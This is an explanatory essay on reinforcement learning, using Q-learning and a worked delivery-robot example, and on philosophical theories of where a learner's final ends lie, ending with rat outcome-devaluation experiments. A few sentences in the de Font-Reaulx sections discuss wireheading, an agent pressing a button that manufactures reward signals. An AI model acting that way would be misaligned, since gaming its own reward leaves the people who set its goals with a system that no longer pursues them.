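# Reward, value functions and where a reinforcement learner's final ends are found

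## Reward, value and the difference between final and derived desires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a number called reward. Programs have learned backgammon and Atari video games this way, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn. People readily describe these systems as wanting reward, and as wanting other things because they lead to reward. This fits an old philosophical distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. Some philosophers now match these two kinds of wanting to two quantities in reinforcement learning theory, the reward a learner receives and its estimates of future reward.

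### States, rewards and values

At each step, the learner, or agent, is in some state, such as a place in a building or a position on a board, and takes one of the actions available there. The environment then moves it to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The reward function determines which events produce which number. In the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy is whatever selects its actions, which may be a rule, a table or a neural network.

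An agent that took the largest reward on offer at every step would often do badly, because a step that pays nothing can open the way to one that pays a great deal. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), does the shrinking:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 a step after that. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10.

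The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Most methods in the field rely on this relation, called the Bellman equation. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience, and its estimates can be wrong.

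### A delivery robot

A small task illustrates all of this. A robot with a parcel to deliver starts in a hall. It can go forward to a landing, for a reward of 0, or take the side door, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the task. From the landing, it can go forward into the office, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, or go back to the hall, for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

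Working backwards gives the values under the best policy. Entering the office gives a reward of 10 and nothing follows, so going forward from the landing is worth 10. No other course can beat that, because 10 is the largest reward in the building and the robot can collect it only once. The landing is therefore worth 10. Going forward from the hall gives a reward of 0 and leads to the landing, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The side door is worth only 5, so the hall is worth 9. Going back to the hall from the landing is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

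| State | Action | Reward at that step | What follows | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | forward | 0 | the landing | 9 |
| Hall | side door | 5 | the task ends | 5 |
| Landing | forward (into the office) | 10 | the task ends | 10 |
| Landing | back | 0 | the hall | 8.1 |

In the hall, a robot that compared rewards would take the side door (5 against 0), while one that compares values goes forward (9 against 5). The better choice also depends on the discount factor. If it were below 0.5, the value of going forward would be less than 5, and the side door would be better under the same reward function.

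### How a learner gets its values

The derivation above used full knowledge of the building. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 PhD thesis, does without it. According to Royal Holloway, Watkins's university, the algorithm could in principle learn the best way to act without modelling either the transition probabilities or the expected rewards. The agent keeps one number for each action in each state, and after every step it revises the number for the action it has just taken:

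Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest current estimate for any action a′ in s′, or zero if the task has ended. Adding r to γ times this maximum gives a new estimate of the action's value. The bracket is the prediction error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error to correct, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the stored estimate on the left.

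Oddly, this rule corrects a guess using a later guess. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, illustrates this with a weather forecast. On Monday, someone puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%. She could wait until Saturday to find out how good the forecast was, or she could lower Monday's figure on Tuesday if the chance then looks like 60%.

The same thing happens in the hall. Suppose all four of the robot's numbers start at zero, α is 0.5, and the robot goes forward twice on each trip. The first trip raises the landing's "forward" number to 5 but leaves the hall's at 0, because the landing's numbers were still zero when the robot got there. On the second trip the hall's "forward" number rises to 2.25, half of 0.9 × 5, and the landing's rises to 7.5. The hall's number is 4.5 after the third trip and about 6.2 after the fourth. The robot has never received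 a reward in the hall, and the number there grows because the landing's has grown.

This also shows why the robot must sometimes try actions that look inferior. If its first move is through the side door, that entry goes to 2.5 while "forward" stays at 0, and a robot that always picks the higher number will use the side door forever. Designers therefore usually have the agent choose at random a small fraction of the time. In 1992, Watkins and Peter Dayan gave the first rigorous proof that the agent's estimates converge to the true values under the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state, stores its estimates in a table and shrinks α in a suitable way.

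### Choosing from a store, choosing by looking ahead

Q-learning is a model-free method. When the trained robot stands in the hall, it looks up two numbers, 9 and 5, and takes the action with the higher one. These cached values summarize past experience, so the robot does not predict what will follow each action. A model-based robot instead stores the facts that "forward" leads from the hall to the landing and from the landing to the office, along with the reward for each step. It computes the 9 at the moment of choice by working through the possible futures. If it learns that builders have blocked the way from the landing to the office, it can change one entry and replan immediately, whereas the model-free robot needs new trips before its values change. Haas notes that psychologists and neuroscientists often associate model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed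 choice.

Both robots use value estimates when they choose. This is common but not necessary, because a policy is enough to produce behaviour. Some methods adjust a policy directly, keeping whichever versions earn more reward, and never estimate value.

A trained Q-learning agent can also act without reward. In the Q-learning rule, reward appears only inside the bracket, which is used only to update the numbers in the table. Once training ends, the designer can freeze the table and send the robot out to work. It will keep walking to the office whether or not anything in the building still issues a 10 when it arrives, because it needs only the stored numbers to choose an action. If an agent keeps learning in use, however, reward continues to change the numbers that determine its choices.

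### Wanting for its own sake and wanting as a means

A person who grinds coffee beans in the morning usually does so because she wants to drink coffee. Her desire to grind them is derived, or instrumental, because it depends on another desire (to drink coffee) and a belief (that grinding the beans will help her make it). Her desire for coffee may also be derived, if she drinks it only to stay awake. Hume observed that such chains stop somewhere. A man exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. A desire at which the chain stops is a final desire, also called intrinsic or terminal.

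A person can have both a final and a derived desire for the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of the author's father, who wants his son to do well for the son's own sake and also because worrying about him would keep the father awake. The entry also distinguishes instances of an end from steps towards it. Someone who wants to be tolerant, and therefore refrains from shouting at a drunk in the street, is not using restraint as a means to tolerance, because the restraint is itself tolerant behaviour.

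There is fairly wide agreement about how derived desires arise. A rational person who wants an end, and comes to think that some means would make it likelier, will come to want the means too. She will want it more strongly the more she wants the end and the more useful she thinks the means is. Her derived desire should therefore fade if she stops wanting the end or stops thinking the means would help. If the coffee drinker goes off coffee, or finds out that the tin holds ready-ground coffee, she should also lose her desire to grind beans.

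*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a formula for this. An outcome's value to someone is its intrinsic value plus its impact on every other outcome she cares about. The impact is the difference between the value she can expect if the outcome occurs and if it does not. In the paper's example, a woman named Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose, using invented figures, that having flu is worth −100 to her, that not having it is worth 0, and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. She can then expect −4 with the vaccine and −10 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her, all of it derived. If she were immune anyway, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

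### The standard mapping

The formula has the same form as the Bellman equation, with an immediate part plus a part that comes from what follows. This similarity is the attraction of what may be called the standard mapping, in which reward corresponds to final desire and value estimates correspond to derived desire. Ordering an ice cream has high value but no reward, and eating it has the reward. Haas makes the same distinction with coffee, where only the drinking is rewarding and the grinding has expected value because it leads to the drinking. Values also depend on rewards as derived desires depend on final ones, since without rewards there would be nothing for values to predict, just as nobody would want means if nobody wanted ends. A reward that is distant or unlikely adds less value to the steps before it, just as a distant or doubtful end adds less strength to the desire for the means.

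More precisely, the mapping divides each action value into a final part, which is the reward for the step itself, and a derived part, which is the remainder. For the robot, "forward" in the hall has a final value of 0 and a derived value of 9, while "forward" on the landing has a final value of 10 and a derived value of 0. If the designer had also given a reward of 1 for reaching the landing, "forward" in the hall would be worth 10, of which 1 would be final and 9 derived. The robot would then be like the father who wants his son's welfare both for its own sake and for what it leads to. De Font-Reaulx's measure has a different zero point because it subtracts the value of what would have happened otherwise. With the robot's discount applied, the step to the landing is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on this measure, but the order of preference stays the same.

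On the standard mapping, then, the robot has a final desire for the office and a derived desire for the landing. Its final end is being in the office with the parcel, the event that earns the 10, and not the number itself. De Font-Reaulx warns against confusing reward with value. An observer who assumed that people choose what rewards them would see Miriam choose the vaccine and conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In the same way, someone who saw the robot head for the landing every morning could easily conclude that it finds the landing itself rewarding.

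The textbook setting places the reward function in the environment because the agent cannot change it at will. This is harmless for an engineered robot, since an engineer wrote the function, but animals have no engineer. Haas cites the cognitive scientists Juechems and Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward. An animal experiences the taste of an apple as a sensation like any other, and must somehow assign it a worth itself. Even for a robot, though, a desire is a state of the one who has it. If reward is to be the robot's final desire, and not just its designer's instruction, something in the robot ought to correspond to it.

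Some philosophers have built theories of desire on the mapping and others have rejected it, and much of their disagreement is about whether it still holds when one looks at what each agent stores and uses when it acts. The trained Q-learning robot stores four numbers. In the hall it uses two of them, and neither records that there is an office or that the landing is on the way to it. If reaching the landing itself gave a reward of 9 and ended the task, the entry for the hall would still be 9. The model-based robot does store the office and its reward of 10, but as a prediction, which can be mistaken. A robot with only a policy stores no such numbers. So the mapping might correctly describe the task as the designer set it up and still misdescribe the agent.

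## Rival accounts of where a learner's final ends are

Some philosophers locate a reinforcement learner's final ends in its reward function. Some cognitive scientists locate them in goals that the agent acquires, and think that reward comes from getting closer to those goals. A recent proposal treats reward as evidence about a further quantity, which is what the agent ultimately pursues. On a deflationary view, the question of where the ends are has no determinate answer, because observers ascribe ends to make sense of behaviour.

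### Ends in the reward function

The reward hypothesis says that one can think of any goal or purpose as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the dogmas of modern reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is about how to describe goals. Timothy Schroeder in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Schroeder with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), went further and claimed that desire consists in reward.

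The main theory that Arpaly and Schroeder oppose is that desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn had imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder look instead at the brain system that learns from reward and helps to cause action. They hold that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and that something is a reward if it triggers a particular kind of learning. In their example, Juan is learning to dance. He steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, which makes him more likely to step back at such moments in future, then the smile was a reward and he desired it, perhaps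 as an instance of her approval.

This answers the worry that a reward function in the environment cannot be anybody's desire, since on this theory the relevant reward function is a fact about how a brain works. A woman who is asleep still wants her father to be happy, because her brain remains ready to respond in the right way to the thought that he is, just as a light bulb remains wired to its switch when it is off. The theory also explains why strong desires move people more than weak ones. Strong desires produce larger reward signals, which have a larger effect on the part of the brain that drives movement.

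Many neuroscientists assume a simpler view, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). On this view, reward is an innate signal that a few kinds of stimulus set off, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. He objects that nativism makes science and love mere means of setting off the signal, and that it implies the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal directly (wireheading). Arpaly and Schroeder can avoid both objections. Schroeder thinks a person can desire anything she can perceive or think about, so the list of rewards need not be short, and someone who wants her father to be happy desires his happiness and not the signal in her head.

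Schroeder's theory does not cover derived desires, which Haas notes was intentional. She offers a wider theory on which desiring something means unconsciously attributing either reward or expected value to it. Her theory therefore covers both the desire to drink coffee and the derived desire to grind the beans. This is close to the standard mapping, but Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, adds that reward depends on what the agent is trying to do. Coffee is worth having if the agent wants a productive morning, but not if the agent wants a good night's sleep. If that is right, some goals must already be in place before anything can be rewarding, and the theory needs a source for those goals other than reward. Haas leaves open where rewards come from.

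### Rewards received and rewards expected

Pober (2024), a philosopher who accepts most of the reward theory, raises a harder criticism in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. Pober points out that the reward system computes both the reward it expects and the reward it receives, and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the way the system registers the reward it receives, but Pober thinks desire belongs with the reward it expects.

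Pober gives two cases. Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them to be polite, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer remembers adoring a certain chocolate bar as a child. He buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it turns out to be sickly. The original theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted the chocolate for years. Its defenders can say that Marge always wanted something more general, such as things that taste like chicken, and did not know that frog legs were among them. Pober accepts that this reply is available but thinks it explains desires other than the ones Marge and Homer seem to have.

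Pober's main argument is that desires move people to get things, so they have to be active before the thing arrives. In a 1992 experiment by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues, monkeys earned apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine system, which is thought to carry the learning signal, responded when the juice came. Once they had learned the task, it responded to the light instead. Only an expectation is active early enough to move the monkey to press the lever. So on Pober's account, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming.

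The defender's reply is that a lasting desire can explain a choice without becoming active at the moment of choice. The monkey's brain was disposed to treat juice as a reward from the start, and this disposition taught it to respond to the light. Someone who thinks that a lasting desire can work by training other states need not accept Pober's assumption that a momentary urge is the lasting desire itself in an active state.

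Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that the difference is in how people use the two states. Someone can believe that tomorrow will be sunny in Boston and also want it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, but if it rains she should give up the belief, whereas if she had a weather machine she should use it to satisfy the desire.

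The choice between the two theories affects how much addicts are to blame. According to the evidence Pober uses, addictive drugs make the brain overestimate future reward but don't change its response to reward received. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that part of what drives an addict is not a desire of hers, and that she is therefore less to blame for acting on it. If Pober is right, the inflated expectation is the desire, and this excuse fails. He admits that the researchers who produced the evidence interpret these brain systems differently.

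Suppose the delivery robot carries its reward function on board, and overnight the designer changes the reward for entering the office from 10 to 0. The next morning, its stored numbers are still 9 and 10. On the original theory, the robot has already stopped wanting to be in the office, while on Pober's theory it keeps wanting to be there until a few unrewarded trips have lowered the numbers.

### Can a learner revise its own reward function?

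If a learner's final ends are in its reward function, it may be stuck with them. Sripada argues that it is in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk given in May 2026. A designer or biology has to supply the reward function in advance, and learning then improves the agent's actions by that function's standard. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes may choose grapes by accident or because its estimates are wrong, but otherwise it will choose cheese. Nor can it learn to prefer grapes, because the learning that might change its preference treats cheese as success. The Q-learning rule works this way too, since it uses reward to update the agent's estimates but never alters the reward function. Sripada concludes that agents of this kind cannot be truly responsible for what they do.

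Sripada considers several ways out. The agent could have a second, higher reward function for choosing among possible reward functions, but then the higher one is fixed. It could instead have an abstract aim, such as doing whatever morality requires, and work out by reasoning what that is. But an agent might equally start with the aim of doing whatever serves its selfish interests, and then the moral principles it discovered by reasoning would not motivate it.

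The most interesting suggestion is an analogy with belief. Two people who start with different opinions will converge if they get enough evidence, provided neither was absolutely certain at the outset. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would converge on the right aims in the same way. Sripada replies that opinions correspond instead to value estimates, since experience changes these. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which a learner scores its opinions, and evidence does not revise that standard.

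Sripada holds that the reward function is fixed, but that people can still acquire new final ends through a process he calls attachment. A child isn't born caring about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, but he may be born ready to respond to time spent with his father and friends, and to displays of athletic skill. Through these experiences the team becomes a reward object, and its successes and failures then produce reward signals in his head. When Sripada calls the reward function fixed, he means that this innate basis for attachment is fixed, along with the way it directs attachment to things in the agent's surroundings.

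The concession is larger than it looks, because if, after his father has died and his friends have moved away, the grown man's mood still depends on how the Lions do, he has a final end he was not born with. A fixed basis for attachment limits what he can come to care about, but what he does care about also depends on where he grew up. Sripada only sketches how attachment works, suggesting that it may be a kind of statistical learning in which the brain infers a hidden cause behind the things it already responds to.

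### Goals that generate reward

*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) instead treats goals as primary and reward as a by-product of approaching them. It starts with the body, which has desired levels of water, food and warmth, called setpoints. A drive is the gap between the present level and the desired one. In a model by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, the agent combines these gaps into a single distance from its setpoints. The reward for an action is the distance before it minus the distance after it.

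Suppose that an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its straight-line distance from its setpoints is 5, since 4² + 3² = 5². Drinking one unit leaves it 3 short of each and reduces the distance to about 4.24, so the drink brings a reward of 0.76. Eating one unit brings only 0.53, so the animal prefers to drink. If it were short only of water, each unit would bring a reward of 1, which is why an experimenter who works with thirsty monkeys can treat the water as the reward. If the animal needed nothing, another drink would take it past the setpoint and bring a reward of −1. The reward for a drink therefore depends on the animal's state, which is awkward for the view that reward comes from the outside world.

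Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire further setpoints for things like money, professional status and moral worth. On their account, a schoolgirl decides to become a lawyer and then does what brings her closer to that goal, such as applying to law school, studying for exams and going out less, rather than searching every possible future for the one with the most reward. The account makes good sense of why people work hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain for no apparent reward except finishing. It also fits a finding that New York taxi drivers tend to stop for the day once they have earned a certain sum, even when fares are plentiful, whereas someone maximising income would work longer on those days.

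Another of their pieces of evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants in an experiment stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and tended to choose whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex tracked the imbalance and its correction. But the experiment paid participants according to the smaller of the two numbers, so someone who cared only about the money would also have tried to keep them equal. The experimenters say that converting both animals into money limits what one can conclude.

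On this account, a learner's final ends are found in the states it stores as desired, not in its reward. Suppose a delivery robot stores "in the office with the parcel" as its desired state and measures its distance from that state in steps. It gets a reward of 1 for going from the hall to the landing and another 1 for going on into the office. The standard mapping would give the robot a final desire for the landing, because the step there has its own reward. Juechems and Summerfield can say, more plausibly, that the robot's only final end is being in the office with the parcel and that the reward at the landing measures progress.

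This account has difficulty explaining where goals come from. We can safely assume that the setpoint for water is innate, but not that the goal of becoming a lawyer is. A reinforcement learning explanation would be that an agent adopts a goal because of the reward it is expected to bring, but on this account the reward comes from approaching the goal, so the explanation is circular. De Font-Reaulx describes the problem as a regress, since acquiring a goal looks like learning, learning needs a target, and the goal was supposed to be that target.

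Juechems and Summerfield recognize the circularity and offer partial answers. Simple needs may give rise to simple goals, which in turn require more complex ones, so a long chain of goals that began with hunger could lead a person to a career in law. Friends and advertisers also suggest goals to people. They admit that, beyond this, nobody knows how the mind sets its goals, and they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

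The first reply concedes too much. If she wants to be a lawyer only because the law pays for food and shelter, her desire is derived and her final ends are the innate setpoints, which is close to nativism. The appeal to friends and chance does better, because it stops the regress by denying that people acquire all their goals by learning towards a target. A girl who takes up the law because her aunt did has acquired a goal without optimising anything. But the theory then gives no account of why she acquired this goal rather than another, or of whether it was a mistake. Its proponents also concede that goals do not explain everything, since people buy shoes on impulse and eat dessert when they are full.

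### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks that these disputes come from giving reward two roles. It is the teaching signal, which has to be simple and able to update value estimates, and it is also the target, which the agent tries to maximize. In the textbook setting one number fills both roles. He argues that in natural agents the teaching signal is an innate reward signal, which is evidence about the target, a separate quantity he calls basic value.

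He compares this with seeing how far away something is. Light from a tree produces a signal on the retina, which the brain uses to form and update a representation of the tree's distance. Similarly, cheese produces a reward signal in a mouse, which updates the mouse's estimate of how good cheese is. On this view, the estimate is about the cheese rather than the reward signal, just as the representation is about the tree rather than the retinal signal.

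The formal model adds a hidden parameter θ (theta) to the Markov decision process. This parameter determines the basic value of each step, u_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The agent never observes θ, but after each step it receives an observation whose probability depends on θ, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. It values an action by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

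Suppose the robot thinks being in the office with the parcel is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, because the recipient may have left. It then values going in at 6, and the discounted value of going forward from the hall is 5.4, slightly better than the side door at 5. If it reads a notice that raises the probability of 2 to three quarters, the value of the office falls to 4 and the side door becomes better, although the robot has received no reward in the meantime. In De Font-Reaulx's everyday example, he wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less.

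An agent can learn in this way without Bayes' rule by using the signal in place of reward in the ordinary update rule. Under the usual assumptions about tables and repeated visits, its estimates will still converge to the correct values if the signal after each step equals, on average, the basic value of that step. If the signal in the office is sometimes 7 and sometimes 13 but averages 10, the robot ends up with the same 9 in the hall as before. A signal that is wrong on average can mislead the robot. If the side door has a basic value of 5 but its signal averages 12, the robot will learn to take the side door, and more experience will not correct the mistake. In de Font-Reaulx's own example, the hidden target is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar.

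This gives him an answer to wireheading. An agent that aims at basic value has no reason to press a button that manufactures reward signals, because those signals would be false evidence about its target. People can learn to discount such signals as they learn to discount an optical illusion. An online commenter who signs as paul dfr and defends the same distinction adds that an agent unsure of its reward signal has a reason to avoid irreversible acts, in case later evidence shows that what it took to be valuable was not. The account also avoids the regress about goals, because the target stays the same and a new goal is a changed estimate of what has basic value.

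De Font-Reaulx concludes that nothing has final or derived value "full stop". On the standard mapping, the 10 for the office is given and the 9 for the landing is an estimate. On his account, both are estimates of basic value, and evidence can change either. A father's concern for his son and his concern to catch the right bus are states of the same kind. The mathematics still separates the basic value of a step from the value of what comes after it, but no desire is final in the sense of having no further reasons behind it.

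De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity by its role in the mind, where it regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that he needs to believe in objective values for this. For example, he imagines Kurt, who aims at holiness. One can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

This explains Kurt's case but leaves a problem for the account of learning. Calling the signal for sugar misleading requires a fact about the agent's target, which neither the signal nor the estimates can supply, because both favour sugar. An engineer can stipulate a robot's target, but a critic can say of a person that she simply wants sugar, and that health is somebody else's idea of what she ought to want. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a further question whether anything in the world makes value estimates accurate. Sripada's argument also applies here, since the agent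 needs some starting view of what its signals are evidence for, which it cannot learn from those signals.

### Ends as a way of making sense of behaviour

All of these accounts assume that the learner has final ends to find. On a view associated above all with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to have desires is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by ascribing desires. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) gives a related account, on which desiring something is having a characteristic pattern of acting and reacting, rather than a stored representation or a brain structure associated with reward. Such patterns can be incomplete, and then there may be no fact about whether someone wants a thing for its own sake.

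Interpretationism is attractive because people successfully ascribe ends to dogs, chess programs and one another without knowing how they work inside. An observer who watches the robot go from the hall to the landing to the office every morning can say that it wants to be in the office, or that it wants to deliver parcels and goes to the office to do so. Both descriptions predict what she sees. If she asks which is correct, an interpretationist will tell her to use whichever helps her more.

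Critics will object that the answer is often determinate. Given a tin of ready-ground coffee, someone who grinds beans only to drink coffee will stop grinding, while someone who loves grinding for its own sake will not. An interpretationist can accept this test and any others critics propose, because on this view ends are as determinate as such tests make them. Quinn's radio man is not a serious problem for the view either. He never looks forward to a radio coming on and is not disappointed when it stays silent, so most of the pattern that would count as having an end is missing.

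The remaining dispute is about two agents that would do the same thing in every circumstance, one by looking up its actions in a vast table and the other by predicting where its actions lead. An interpretationist has to give them the same ends. Someone who looks for ends in what an agent stores can say that, when both go to the office, the agent that predicts wants to be there and the one that uses the table only has a habit of going.

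### Three questions for each case

Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that reward can also be located in the way an agent represents its possible states. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, distinguishes the reward function, which is out in the world, from desires, which the agent defines over its learned model of the world. Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a network during training but need not become something the trained network seeks.

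To compare the accounts across different agents, it helps to ask what each agent consults when it acts. A reward function that plays no part in the choice can be an end only indirectly, through what it has taught the agent. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that even far-sighted plans generally rely on a learned value function, not on the true reward function. The answer is not always clear, however, since Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, hold that even methods that adjust a policy directly are not free of value.

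Derived desires should fade with the ends behind them, so a change in reward is the nearest thing to an experiment on final ends. It matters how quickly the agent responds and whether it has to experience the new reward first. Unlike the robot with stored numbers, a planner that knew of the overnight change to the office's reward would turn to the side door that morning.

The accounts ordinarily hardly differ on the delivery robot's final end, since nearly everyone can agree that it is trying to get to the office. They start to differ when reaching the office no longer brings reward, or when the robot is rewarded for something else along the way.

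## Stored action values: rats that work for food they no longer want

Psychologists have long changed rats' rewards much as the designer changed the delivery robot's overnight. In a procedure called outcome devaluation, they train a rat to press a lever for food, turn the rat against the food, and then test whether it still presses. In the classic results, rats with a little training press less afterwards, while heavily trained rats keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat. Every account of where a learner's ends are has difficulty with the heavily trained rats.

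### Turning a rat against its food

A hungry rat first learns that pressing a lever delivers sugar pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds of this, the rat stops eating the pellets. Finally, the experimenter puts the lever back and counts the presses, without delivering any pellets.

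The test withholds the food because, if pellets still came, a rat that pressed would get something it now found disgusting and learn to press less. Even a learner with only stored values would do this, because each bad pellet would lower its value for pressing. Without pellets, a rat that presses less than other rats from the start must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. The comparison with other rats is essential because pressing dies away without food in any case.

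In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats with two kinds of food, one earned by pressing a lever and the other given free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Because both groups had acquired an aversion, general wariness could not explain a difference between them. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

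This was evidence against an old theory that reward only strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Such a link contains no information about the food, so spoiling the food should not change it. The rats had evidently stored something about which food the lever brought.

The following year, Adams reported that this depended on how much training the rats had had. He gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the pellets aversive. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than their controls, but the rats with 500 pressed about as much as theirs. Many psychologists think that habits form this way, and that with repetition the sight of the lever and its surroundings comes to control the pressing instead of the expected outcome.

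Long training does not always produce a habit. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats' responses stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In another experiment, rats had long training with both a lever and a chain, then ate their fill of the food. They kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain less. Whether a habit forms must therefore depend on the response and the set-up as well as the number of repetitions.

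### Testing for belief and desire

In 1990 Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a philosophical use for such experiments. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if there is experimental evidence that it rests on both, combined as they rationally should be. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, sets out their two criteria. An agent meets the belief criterion if it shows evidence of knowing how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion if it shows evidence of wanting the outcome. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* states explicitly that the agent has to want the outcome at the moment of choice, so a heavily trained rat doesn't meet the desire criterion just because it wanted the pellets when it learned to press.

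Devaluation changes what the animal wants but not what the lever does. To test whether an animal acts on a belief about what its action does, an experimenter can instead change the action's effect. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small light because food reliably followed it. The experimenters then arranged that a peck cancelled the food. The bird pecked, got nothing, and gradually stopped. Once it had stopped, food followed the light again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and such cycles often continue indefinitely. The bird may well have wanted food, but its pecking did not rest on a belief about what pecking did, because getting food by not pecking set it pecking again.

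Failing a test of this kind does not prove that an animal lacks the relevant belief or desire. As Heyes and Dickinson point out, the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, making a rat thirsty instead of hungry may not by itself change its desire for sugar solution. In Dickinson's experiments with G. R. Dawson, this switch changed rats' pursuit of the solution only if they had already had a chance to consume it and some food pellets while thirsty.

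Bernard Balleine reported a similar result in 1992. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them before the test. When the lever gave no food, the fed rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. Once pressing brought food again, the fed rats stopped within a few trials. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explains that these rats had only ever eaten this food when hungry and so still attached a positive value to it. They had to eat it when full to learn that it was not worth having. Adams's rats did not lack the relevant experience, because they had already been ill after eating the pellets.

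Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to perform one action and then another to earn a pellet. When tested after a full meal, they performed the first action as often as hungry rats did but the second much less often. Rats that had previously eaten the pellets while full also performed the first action less often. Dickinson and Balleine think the action closest to the food depends on a system that responds immediately to the state of the body, while earlier actions depend on what the animal has learned about the food's value. If so, a rat can be indifferent to food and still start working for it.

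### Planning and stored values in competition

Cutting the delivery robot's office reward to 0 overnight is the same test. In the morning, the robot with stored values still goes forward, because its old values are 9 for going forward and 5 for the side door. A planner that knows about the change recalculates the values. Entering the office from the landing is now worth 0, so the best action from the landing is to go back and take the side door, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Going forward from the hall is then worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, which is less than 5, so the planner takes the side door immediately.

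The robot with stored values does catch up if it goes on learning. Suppose its learning rate is 0.5 and it makes no random moves. On the first morning it enters the office and gets nothing, so the landing's "forward" value falls from 10 to 5. On the next trip, when the robot reaches the landing, going back to the hall has a higher value, 8.1. In the hall, going forward still has a higher value than the side door, so the robot returns to the landing and keeps moving between the two. Each place's value is updated from the other's, so both fall only a little on each pass. The robot leaves the hall nine times on this trip before it tries the office again. After that, it uses the side door.

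Adams's rats resembled the planner after short training and the robot with stored values after long training. To explain the change, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has a planning system, which relies on the prefrontal cortex, and a cached system, which relies on part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. In their account, each system estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the choice.

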